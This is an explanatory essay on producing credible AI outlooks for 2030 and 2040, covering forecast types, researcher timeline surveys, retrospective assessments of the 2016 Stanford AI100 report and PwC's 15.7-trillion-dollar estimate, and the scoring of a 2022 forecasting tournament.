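# Credible AI outlooks for 2030 and 2040: what they require and how to produce them

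## What an outlook for 2030 or 2040 has to predict, and why it is hard

An AI outlook describes in a structured way what the economy and society may look like at a specific future date, given what artificial intelligence (AI) may be able to do by then. Governments use outlooks to plan schooling, taxation and electricity supply, and companies use them to decide on investment. Some authors extrapolate past trends, some survey several hundred economists, and some write a story.

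### Kinds of outlook

Published outlooks mix four kinds of statement, which call for different tests.

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, with a probability or a range, that someone can later check. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how well the best AI system would score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 33 percent by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one quarter's set of problems soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the forecast was specific enough for anyone to see that it was probably too cautious.

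A projection calculates where a measured trend leads if it continues. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the "time horizon", which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. In December 2025 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, at 50 percent success. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If that pace continued for five more years, the horizon would double between eight and nine times, from five hours to about 1,900, which is close to a working year. This calculation does not establish whether the pace will hold.

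A scenario is a description of one possible future, usually without a probability, for tracing consequences or testing plans. In February 2026 the firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an account of collapsing white-collar work that it wrote as if in July 2028. Its authors called it hypothetical and not a prediction, according to Geo News' *Can humans survive AI?*

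A conditional forecast is a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another happens. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts to forecast US economic growth on the assumption that AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The experts forecast growth of around 4 percent a year. Without the assumption, their median forecast was 2.5 percent. Quoting the 4 percent without the assumption misrepresents what the experts forecast.

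### From computing power to society

An outlook has to cover a chain of five links, or assume something about the ones it skips. The first link is inputs: money, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and algorithms (the methods that determine how much a model learns from a given amount of compute). Inputs are the easiest link to observe. For example, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly AI survey.

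Inputs produce capability, meaning what AI systems can do whether or not anyone uses them for it. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use by firms, governments and households, follows capability and can lag far behind it. In the Stanford figures, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 60 to nearly 100 percent in a year. Yet the share of businesses using AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, stayed in single digits in nearly every department. Chatbots and similar tools spread much faster, reaching 53 percent of the population within three years, so an outlook has to define what it counts as adoption.

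The fourth link is the economic effect, which economists measure in three main ways. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and it rises when a country gets more out of the same workers and machines. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers instead of owners of capital. GDP can rise while the labour share falls, so many workers may not gain even as the country grows richer.

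All three measures require a comparison with the path the economy would have followed without AI, which nobody can observe. Typical medium-run forecasts put US growth at 2.0 percent a year. If AI adds half a percentage point a year, the economy of 2030 will be about 2 percent larger than it would have been, a difference that a mild recession could hide. Economists already disagree about AI's recent effects. Karger and colleagues cite one study that found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI. They also cite Danish research that found a similar fall but no strong link to whether firms had adopted AI.

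The last things to predict are social effects: who gains, what happens to people who lose work, and how schools and politics respond. These depend on decisions that no one has made yet and on public opinion, which matters because the public votes. In the Stanford data, 73 percent of US experts view AI's effect on the job market positively, compared with 23 percent of the public.

Errors multiply along this chain. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI can do 40 percent of a country's work, that firms use it for half of that, and that it saves a quarter of the cost wherever they use it. The saving is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 5 percent of all costs. If each figure is wrong by a factor of 1.5, which would be a good result for a forecast ten years ahead, the true saving is 17 percent if all three were too low and 1.5 percent if all three were too high. If the errors are independent, they partly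 cancel, and the combined error is typically about a factor of two. But they are probably not independent, since a forecaster who overrates capability is likely to overrate the speed of adoption too.

The chain also has two feedback loops. Revenue from AI pays for more compute, and AI systems help to write the next generation of AI systems. It is unclear how strong the second loop will become. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that the progress of 2018 to 2024 would soon be repeated in two years. AI forecasting experts put it at 20 percent, and superforecasters, who have a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, put it at 8 percent.

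### Why the horizon matters

An economy that grows at an annual rate *g* for *n* years ends up (1 + *g*)ⁿ times its starting size. From 2026, *n* is 4 for 2030 and 14 for 2040.

| Growth per year from 2026 | Size in 2030 (2026 = 1) | Size in 2040 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.10 | 1.41 |
| 4% | 1.17 | 1.73 |
| 15% | 1.75 | 7.1 |

The first two rates come from Karger and colleagues' survey. No large rich economy has sustained a rate of 15 percent, but some theorists consider even higher rates. Karger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year once AI can do most work.

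In 2030, the economy growing at 4 percent a year is about 6 percent larger than the one growing at 2.5 percent. By 2040 the gap is 23 percent, and the economy growing at 15 percent is five times the size of the slowest one. Growth could also speed up partway through. An economy that grows at 2.5 percent until 2030 and at 15 percent afterwards is 1.10 times its 2026 size in 2030, the same as the slow case, so the GDP figures for 2030 can't distinguish the two. By 2040 it is about 4.5 times its 2026 size.

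An outlook for 2030 can reasonably give a central estimate with a range, because most of that year's workers, power stations and factories already exist, though a careful author will still give some probability to the third row. A single figure for 2040 mostly reflects an unstated guess about which row is right. A more useful outlook for that year gives a conditional forecast for each row and the signs that would show which condition is coming true.

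### What the date refers to: surveys of AI researchers

People who give different dates for "human-level AI" are often predicting different events. The long series of surveys of AI researchers shows how much the definition matters.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early survey of four groups, conducted in 2012 and 2013, in which 170 of the 549 people contacted replied. Respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance that machines could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answer was 2040. The mean was 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pulled it up. The sample was also lopsided, since 72 of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human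 abilities.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run a larger survey since 2016. In its best-known wave, in October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports two headline dates from that wave. The survey asked one group when "unaided machines" could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the 50 percent date was 2047. It asked another group when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which it called full automation of labour, and the 50 percent date was 2116.

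The two dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because respondents were told in both questions to "Think feasibility, not adoption". RAND's review describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, but the wording ruled that out. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. They point out that respondents were told to assume that science would continue without disruption only in the task question, and that the occupation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Perhaps thinking about specific occupations first made full automation seem further off.

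A smaller change in wording also changed the answers. Some respondents received fixed probabilities and gave years, while others received fixed years and gave probabilities. For the task question, the 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve crosses 50 percent in 2047, so that date is not the answer of a typical respondent. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) pooled the two questions and recommended a range instead of a single year, from a 20 percent chance by 2048 to an 80 percent chance by 2103.

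| Survey taken in | Respondents | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The gap was already there in the first wave, in 2016, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes. The last row comes from answers that researchers gave in December 2024, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* published more than 18 months later, in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), one in ten of those invited replied, and the researchers who ran the survey think it probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

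All these dates are best read as a record of what researchers believed at the time. In 2023 they expected to wait 22 years for AI that could prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, according to the preprint of the same study (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Three years later, an expert panel counted mathematics among the fields that AI was already transforming (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*).

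Newer polls have not settled the matter because they use their own definitions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives 2050 as the date for AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. This definition is less demanding than the AI Impacts task question because it excludes physical work, yet the date is later.

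### Other sources of difficulty

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. AI has few such cases, and they suggest different speeds of change. Electricity took two to four decades after its first adoption to raise productivity in American manufacturing, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Forecasts vary with the choice of precedent and method. Karger and colleagues compare two of them. The Wharton budget model projects that AI will raise US output by a total of 1.5 percent by 2035, while the OECD estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Over ten years, the OECD figures add up to a gain of 4 to 14 percent.

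Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, become less useful as the systems improve. When researchers introduced MMLU, an exam across 57 subjects, in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent and human experts around 90. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023, and since then the leading models have scored so close together that the test hardly distinguishes them. Developers also tune their models to well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data. Today's benchmarks will almost certainly stop being useful before 2040, so hours of human work or shares of national income are more durable measures for an outlook that far ahead.

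Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about growth in the number of components on a computer chip became an industry timetable, and firms worked to keep up with it because they expected their rivals to. Geo News reports that IBM's shares fell 13 percent after Citrini's scenario was published and that three software companies lost more than 9 percent each, although markets move for many reasons at once. A warning can also prevent the event it describes, and a later scorer would then have to mark it as a failed forecast even though it was useful.

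Many of the people with the best information have a stake in the forecast. In November 2026 several prominent forecasters, within weeks of one another, brought forward their dates for extremely capable AI, largely because of a METR report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. But Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version as commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and METR depends on the company's cooperation for access. The conclusion may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it and must decide how far to trust a figure from inside a firm that gains from appearing to be ahead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Quickly, There's No Time*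 that many of those now revising their dates should have done so months earlier, on evidence that was already public.

The usual way to address doubts about a forecaster is to check their track record. The most important thing to check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about 70 percent of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70 percent likely occur. Measuring calibration takes time and many forecasts with clear resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true. Most older predictions about AI lacked clear criteria, and nobody tracked whether they came true. In one analysis of 95 of them, cited in RAND's review, the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

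Some AI forecasts have now been scored, but mostly over short spans. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group of forecasters was about right on benchmarks for 2025, but too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Predicting AI's capability accurately did not make them accurate about its economic and social effects. One year's results are also little help in judging long-run forecasts. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

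## Two outlooks for 2030 written in 2016 and 2017

Two of the best-known outlooks for 2030 are now about ten years old. One, by a panel of researchers, describes daily life in a city. The other, by a consulting firm, used an economic model and became famous for a single number. Both appeared before the language models behind ChatGPT existed, so they are a good test of how well a method works when the technology changes after publication.

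### The Stanford panel

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) was the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that convenes a new panel of experts every five years. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the first panel, which had 17 members. Most were AI researchers from universities and companies, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, but the panel also included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the legal scholar Ryan Calo.

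A standing committee asked a panel how AI would probably affect a typical North American city by 2030. The committee had considered studying one technology or one field of application, but it preferred a place and a date because the uses of AI affect one another and the society around them. It chose cities because most people live in them, and North America because cities around the world differ too much for a first panel to cover. Because of this focus, the panel left out military uses.

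The work took about a year, according to Stanford News (2016). The panel picked eight domains, reviewed the past fifteen years in each and described what it expected in the next fifteen, using words such as "likely" and "will" rather than probabilities. Grosz and Stone (2018) explain in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that the panel and the committee wanted to start conversations about how society might shape and share the technology. That aim doesn't require scorable forecasts, although the committee also hoped that later readers would learn from the panel's failures and successes in prediction.

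### Five of its domains in late 2026

The panel made its boldest predictions about transport. It wrote that autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace" and cited a forecast of wide adoption by 2020. It predicted that city-dwellers would own fewer cars and live further from work, and that traffic jams and parking problems would become obsolete. In late 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in a number of American cities, but traffic jams persist and people still drive nearly all cars.

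The panel was confident because driverless cars had improved quickly. In 2004 no team finished a driverless desert race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, but by 2016 Google's cars had driven more than 1.5 million miles. The panel assumed that this pace would continue, but the remaining work of handling rare events, winning approval and paying for fleets has taken longer. The panel was more careful in its full chapter on transport than in its overview. There it said it did not know how much better than people the cars would have to be before the public accepted them, or whether total driving would rise or fall.

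The panel was cautious about home robots, and so far it has been right. Brooks had co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and the panel knew that few other products had followed it into people's homes. It expected the cost of reliable machinery to confine robots to narrow jobs "for the foreseeable future". Companies have since begun to offer humanoid robots for the home, but the vacuum cleaner is still the only robot that many households own. The panel thought that research on robot arms might become useful in the home around 2025, which is the only date it gave in this chapter and now looks early.

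In health care, the panel expected software to collect symptoms and suggest diagnoses while physicians supervised. It doubted that fifteen years would bring fully automated radiology, and expected programs that sort scans by urgency or offer a second check. Radiologists do still read the scans. The panel also predicted the obstacles well, including privacy rules, slow regulators and badly designed electronic records. But its health chapter does not mention software that writes up consultations, which hospitals adopted widely in 2025. Physicians in several hospital systems report spending up to 83 percent less time on notes, according to The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress, Bigger Costs*.

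In education, the panel expected automated tutors, online courses that adapt to each student, and virtual reality, all alongside human teachers. It blamed slow adoption on schools' lack of money and the lack of evidence that the tools worked. The panel expected schools to introduce these tools, but ChatGPT avoided both obstacles because students could open it on their own phones before any school had bought it or studied its effects. It can tutor students in almost any subject, but it will also write their essays for them.

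The panel expected AI to replace tasks more than whole jobs in the near term, and it called the loss of all human jobs within a generation highly unlikely. It saw taxi and truck drivers as exposed, and thought that in the long run a larger share of workers might lose well-paid "cognitive" jobs than had lost factory jobs. The order now looks different, since most drivers still have their work while economists are debating early job losses among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. Stanford researchers have built dashboards to track how AI adoption is changing employment, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). So far the evidence doesn't settle whether AI is replacing tasks or jobs.

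### What the panel missed

The panel's largest miss was not foreseeing the general language model. It observed that no "general purpose" AI existed and that each application took years of specialised research. That was accurate in 2016, but the panel assumed it would still be true in 2030. Developers now train one model on an enormous body of text, and the same model drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions. The Decoder reports that the best models outperform the human baselines on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics. The panel had expected people to concentrate on what machines do less well, such as complex reasoning and creative expression.

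It also predicted that older AI methods would return once researchers reached the limits of "end-to-end" deep learning, in which a single neural network learns a whole task from raw data. This was partly right, because developers do combine language models with older tools such as search and program checkers. But most of the progress came from making the networks larger and training them on more data.

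The panel noted that language research was moving towards systems that hold a conversation, and its chapter on entertainment predicted dialogue that would become steadily more human-like, with signs of emotion and empathy. But it did not foresee that the same conversational system would matter in every other chapter. Dividing the report into eight separate domains made this harder to see, because there was no natural place to discuss a tool that works in all of them. Computer programming, which language models have changed early and deeply, was not among the eight.

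The panel assumed that AI would advance gradually. It added that small improvements in technique, computing power or data could occasionally produce "game-changing applications", which is a fair description of what followed. But it didn't estimate the probability of this or adjust its forecasts for particular domains to account for it, so a reader planning a school system or a hospital would have had no reason to act on it.

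The panel was too optimistic about cars and too cautious about language, so discounting all its forecasts on the grounds that experts overrate their own field would have improved the car forecast but made the language forecast worse.

The project's second panel commented on what had changed since 2016 and answered a set of questions that later panels are to answer again every five years, according to Stone (Brown University, 2021). Its report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues, 2021), concluded that many of the harms people had worried about were no longer hypothetical. The third panel reported in November 2026. According to Stanford HAI's summary, it found that AI has developed faster than expected and faster than its governance.

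### PwC's 15.7 trillion dollars

The accounting and consulting firm PwC estimated in *Sizing the prize* (2017) that world GDP could be up to 14 percent higher in 2030 because of AI, a gain of 15.7 trillion dollars. PwC's technical report *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) explains the method.

PwC first estimated AI's effects on productivity and on products separately. For productivity, its economists used the tasks in each job to judge which jobs machines could do, and measured how AI use had correlated with output per worker in different industries and regions. For products, specialists from PwC and the German research organisation Fraunhofer scored nearly 300 uses of AI on criteria such as how much they would improve quality, tailor a product to its buyer or save the buyer time. PwC then assumed a path of adoption for each region.

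It fed the results into a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations for households, firms and governments in which one party's spending is another's income. A computer solves the equations to find the prices at which supply matches demand. PwC's version uses trade data for 57 sectors and 140 countries or regions. When AI raises productivity in the model, incomes and profits rise and people spend more. The profits attract new firms, whose competition lowers prices, which raises spending again. The estimate is the difference in GDP between a world with this AI and one without it.

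PwC put world GDP at about 75 trillion dollars in 2016 and projected a baseline of 114 trillion for 2030 without the gain from AI, which works out to growth of 3.0 percent a year. Adding the 15.7 trillion gain from AI raises the 2030 figure to almost 130 trillion and annual growth by roughly one percentage point, to about 4.0 percent.

Of the 15.7 trillion, 6.6 trillion comes from productivity and 9.1 trillion from consumption, meaning demand for better, more personal and time-saving products. Consumption therefore makes up 58 percent of the gain in 2030, but productivity accounts for about 55 percent over the whole period from 2017 to 2030. The shares differ because the consumption effect depends on new firms entering the market and so arrives late.

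The larger part of the gain also has weaker evidence. PwC found product quality the hardest effect to quantify because there was little quantitative research on it. When PwC assumed that consumers valued better quality 35 percent less, the total fell only to 15.2 trillion. The total was 14.2 trillion with a later, steeper wave of adoption, and 11.2 trillion with a ten-year delay in reaching the expected level of adoption. PwC called this last figure the minimum across its scenarios, but it changed one assumption at a time and kept most of the consumption effect in every run. Without the consumption effect, the total would be about 6.6 trillion.

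A deeper problem is that the baseline already assumes technology will improve at its historical average rate, which depended on a series of major inventions. AI may simply be the next one, in which case it could do everything PwC expected and world GDP would still only reach the baseline of 114 trillion. PwC acknowledged this problem in a box headed "Net effect of AI, not growth prediction". The 15.7 trillion depends on the technical report's assumption that the AI introduced after 2017 comes on top of the trend, which PwC called reasonable and which may be.

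Another doubt is where the gains will go. dw2blog's *Serious questions over PwC's report on the impact of AI on jobs* (2018) examines a related PwC study, which found that job losses and gains in Britain would roughly balance. The blogger agrees that automation is likely to bring large extra profits, but asks how firms will handle the "income effect", through which those profits lead to new spending and jobs. The world model relies on a similar effect. If firms hand the profits to owners who save most of them, demand grows more slowly than in a model where the money circulates quickly.

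The two outlooks are also less independent than they look. PwC's glossary repeats the Stanford panel's definitions of large-scale machine learning and algorithmic game theory almost word for word. It describes language processing as turning human language into "understandable representations" and does not mention writing. Like the panel, PwC treated AI as many specialised applications, and it estimated the value of that technology. If world GDP in 2030 is close to 130 trillion in 2016 dollars, that will not show that the model was right, because a different technology may have produced the growth.

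### How the number travelled

PwC was the first to drop the qualification. *Sizing the prize* says "up to" 14 percent, but the press release of July 2017 states that world GDP "will be 14% higher" (PwC, 2017). PwC's web page for the report captions the figure as the total economic impact "in the period to 2030". The model gives the gain in 2030 alone, but a reader could easily take the caption to mean a sum over all the years until then. fDi Intelligence's *PwC AI is a global economy game changer* rounds the figure down to 15 trillion and describes it as an increase "over the next 15 years".

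Eight years later, Agbaakin (2025) repeated the number in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Growth Catalyst*, a guide for small businesses, writing that AI could add as much as 15.7 trillion dollars to the world economy by 2030. Agbaakin cites Exploding Topics, a website that collects statistics and trends, dated 2025, instead of PwC. "As much as" keeps the qualification, but a reader would take the estimate to be recent. Nothing indicates that PwC made it before modern language models existed, or that it is in 2016 prices.

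Agbaakin next cites Microsoft for a prediction by the research firm IDC that AI will generate a cumulative economic value of 22.3 trillion dollars by 2030. The two figures measure different things, although they look like rival estimates when placed side by side.

### Tests for a headline number

Other firms have published similar figures. PwC's technical report describes three studies, by the consulting firms Analysis Group (2016), McKinsey and Accenture. Agbaakin cites a forecast of the size of the AI market by the research company Fortune Business Insights.

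| Estimate by | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| PwC | $15.7 trillion | Extra world GDP in the year 2030 |
| Analysis Group | $1.49–2.95 trillion | World gain, added up over ten years |
| McKinsey | 0.8–1.4% a year | Addition to growth from automation over 50 years |
| Accenture | $8.3 trillion | Extra US GDP in the year 2035 |
| IDC | $22.3 trillion | Cumulative world "economic value" by 2030 |
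| Fortune Business Insights | $1.77 trillion | Size of the world AI market in 2032 |

Comparing these forecasts requires knowing whether each number is a level in one year, a sum over several years or a growth rate. PwC's 15.7 trillion dollars is the gain in 2030 alone, while IDC's 22.3 trillion is a sum over several years. If PwC's gain rose in a straight line from zero in 2017, it would add up to about 110 trillion dollars by 2030, about five times IDC's figure. McKinsey's range of annual growth rates compounds over fourteen years to between 12 and 21 percent, which includes PwC's 14 percent.

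Inflation can change a figure just as much. PwC's estimate is in real 2016 dollars, which exclude later price increases. If prices rose by 3 percent a year until 2030, the same gain would be almost $24 trillion in 2030 dollars, and comparing the original figure with a nominal GDP forecast would understate the gain by a third. PwC also converted foreign output at market exchange rates, so a strong dollar would make the rest of the world look poorer on this measure.

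A forecast can also be gross or net, depending on whether it subtracts what AI displaces. Market size is gross. If a company replaces a subscription to ordinary software with an AI product at the same price, the AI market grows but total spending does not. PwC's GDP estimate is net, because its model includes lost jobs as well as new ones, but the model assumes that most displaced workers find other work. PwC's figure of 326 million jobs "impacted" in 2030 counts jobs that will come to depend heavily on AI, and PwC warns that they are not necessarily new.

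The Stanford panel pointed out that GDP measures many digital goods badly, so people can become better off while the official figure stays the same. According to an estimate in Stanford's 2026 survey, reported by The AI Track, generative AI tools are worth 172 billion dollars a year to American consumers. Adding that to a GDP forecast would mix two kinds of value.

Any claim about extra output also needs a stated baseline. Accenture compares US growth of 4.6 percent with AI to a baseline of 2.6 percent without it. According to PwC's comparison, McKinsey does not say whether automation's contribution is included in a 1.8 percent productivity forecast or comes on top of it. If it is included, automation keeps growth at its usual rate and is no reason to raise an existing forecast.

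PwC sells advice on AI. In *Sizing the prize* it tells executives that doing nothing "is not a feasible option", and near the end it offers them a consultation. This commercial interest is a reason to check PwC's assumptions, but it doesn't prove that the figure is too high. Facebook funded the Analysis Group study, yet that study's estimate, less than 300 billion dollars a year on average, is by far the lowest for the whole economy.

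Finally, nobody will be able to score PwC's headline claim, even after 2030, because it depends on a comparison with a world without AI, which nobody will observe. PwC could have added forecasts of observable things, such as the share of firms using AI in each region. The Stanford panel's expectations are easier to check, but not before 2030, because driverless taxis could still spread quickly in the next four years. Even then, people will disagree about whether driverless taxis are "commonplace". A forecast that driverless cars would make half of all taxi trips in Phoenix by the end of 2030 would have prevented that disagreement.

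## A 2022 forecasting tournament and its first results

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest in forecasting threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants gave probabilities for events that anyone could later check, which neither the Stanford panel nor PwC did. By mid-2025 enough of the questions had answers for a first round of scoring.

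### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts in one of the threats. The 172 questions had short, medium and long horizons. The short-term questions covered matters such as the best AI score on a particular test within three years, and the longest-term questions ran to 2100.

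Participants worked in teams and went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly moved either group. The team summaries that Hadshar collected suggest why. Participants who expected advanced AI soon cited the language and image models of the previous year or two, while those who expected it late cited some 75 years of AI research in which many optimistic predictions had failed. Both arguments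 started from true facts, and no fact available in 2022 could decide between them. One team conceded that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy for forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It equals (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Answering 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25.

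Under this rule, forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event is 70 percent likely, stating 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Exaggerating to 90 percent gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25, which is worse.

A low score does not always indicate skill. If an event happens in one case out of 20, a person who always answers "zero" gets an average score of 0.05 without knowing anything about the cases. Scores therefore mean little without a comparison to how other people or a simple rule scored on the same questions.

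### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that had known outcomes by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. MATH contains competition problems, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text.

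| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The median domain expert expected an AI system to reach gold level at the olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. One was an experimental OpenAI model that earned 35 of 42 points, according to the company's announcement, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

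On the olympiad question, the experts' Brier score would be 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, which looks like a small difference between two bad forecasts. The logarithmic score, which is −ln(*f*) for an event that happens, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. It would be 2.5 for the experts and 3.8 for the superforecasters, compared with 0.7 for a forecast of 50 percent.

An event with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five, so one such miss proves little. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 500. But improving language models drove all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones. Superforecasters are no longer always the more cautious group. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel survey, they expected AI to handle eight-hour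 software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, while the experts expected this two years later.

By contrast, both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

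In these examples the experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

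However, individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

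### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views about the rest of the century deserve more trust. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. A test with 38 questions spread over several subjects could easily miss a weak link, but for now the scores give no good reason to prefer the experts' long-run views or the superforecasters'.

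Those views differ widely. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance by 2030 and 20.5 percent by 2050, while AI experts gave 9 and 46 percent. Superforecasters gave a 2.75 percent chance that world GDP would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100, while the experts from all fields together gave 19 percent.

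The expert figures on AI come from very few people. Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question. Of the AI experts who later completed a follow-up survey, five had answered the growth question in the tournament, and their median was 25 percent. In the follow-up, which offered no rewards, 23 AI experts answered the same question and their median was 5 percent. The choice of respondents may explain much of the difference.

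The wording of the questions also affected these forecasts. In the follow-up, superforecasters gave AGI a 13 percent chance by 2070, less than they had given it by 2050 in the tournament. The same event cannot be less likely by a later date, but the follow-up question set a higher bar. It required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation, while the tournament question required only that Bostrom agree AGI existed.

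The next large set of questions can be scored in 2030. It includes labour force participation in the OECD countries and the share of American GDP from software and information services. These questions will test the same participants over about eight years, and on economic quantities as well as benchmark scores.

### One-year forecasts of AI

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey with a different group of forecasters and a shorter forecast period. It recruited 421 participants, mainly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast how AI would develop in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of all participants expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI helped to analyse the results.

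| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
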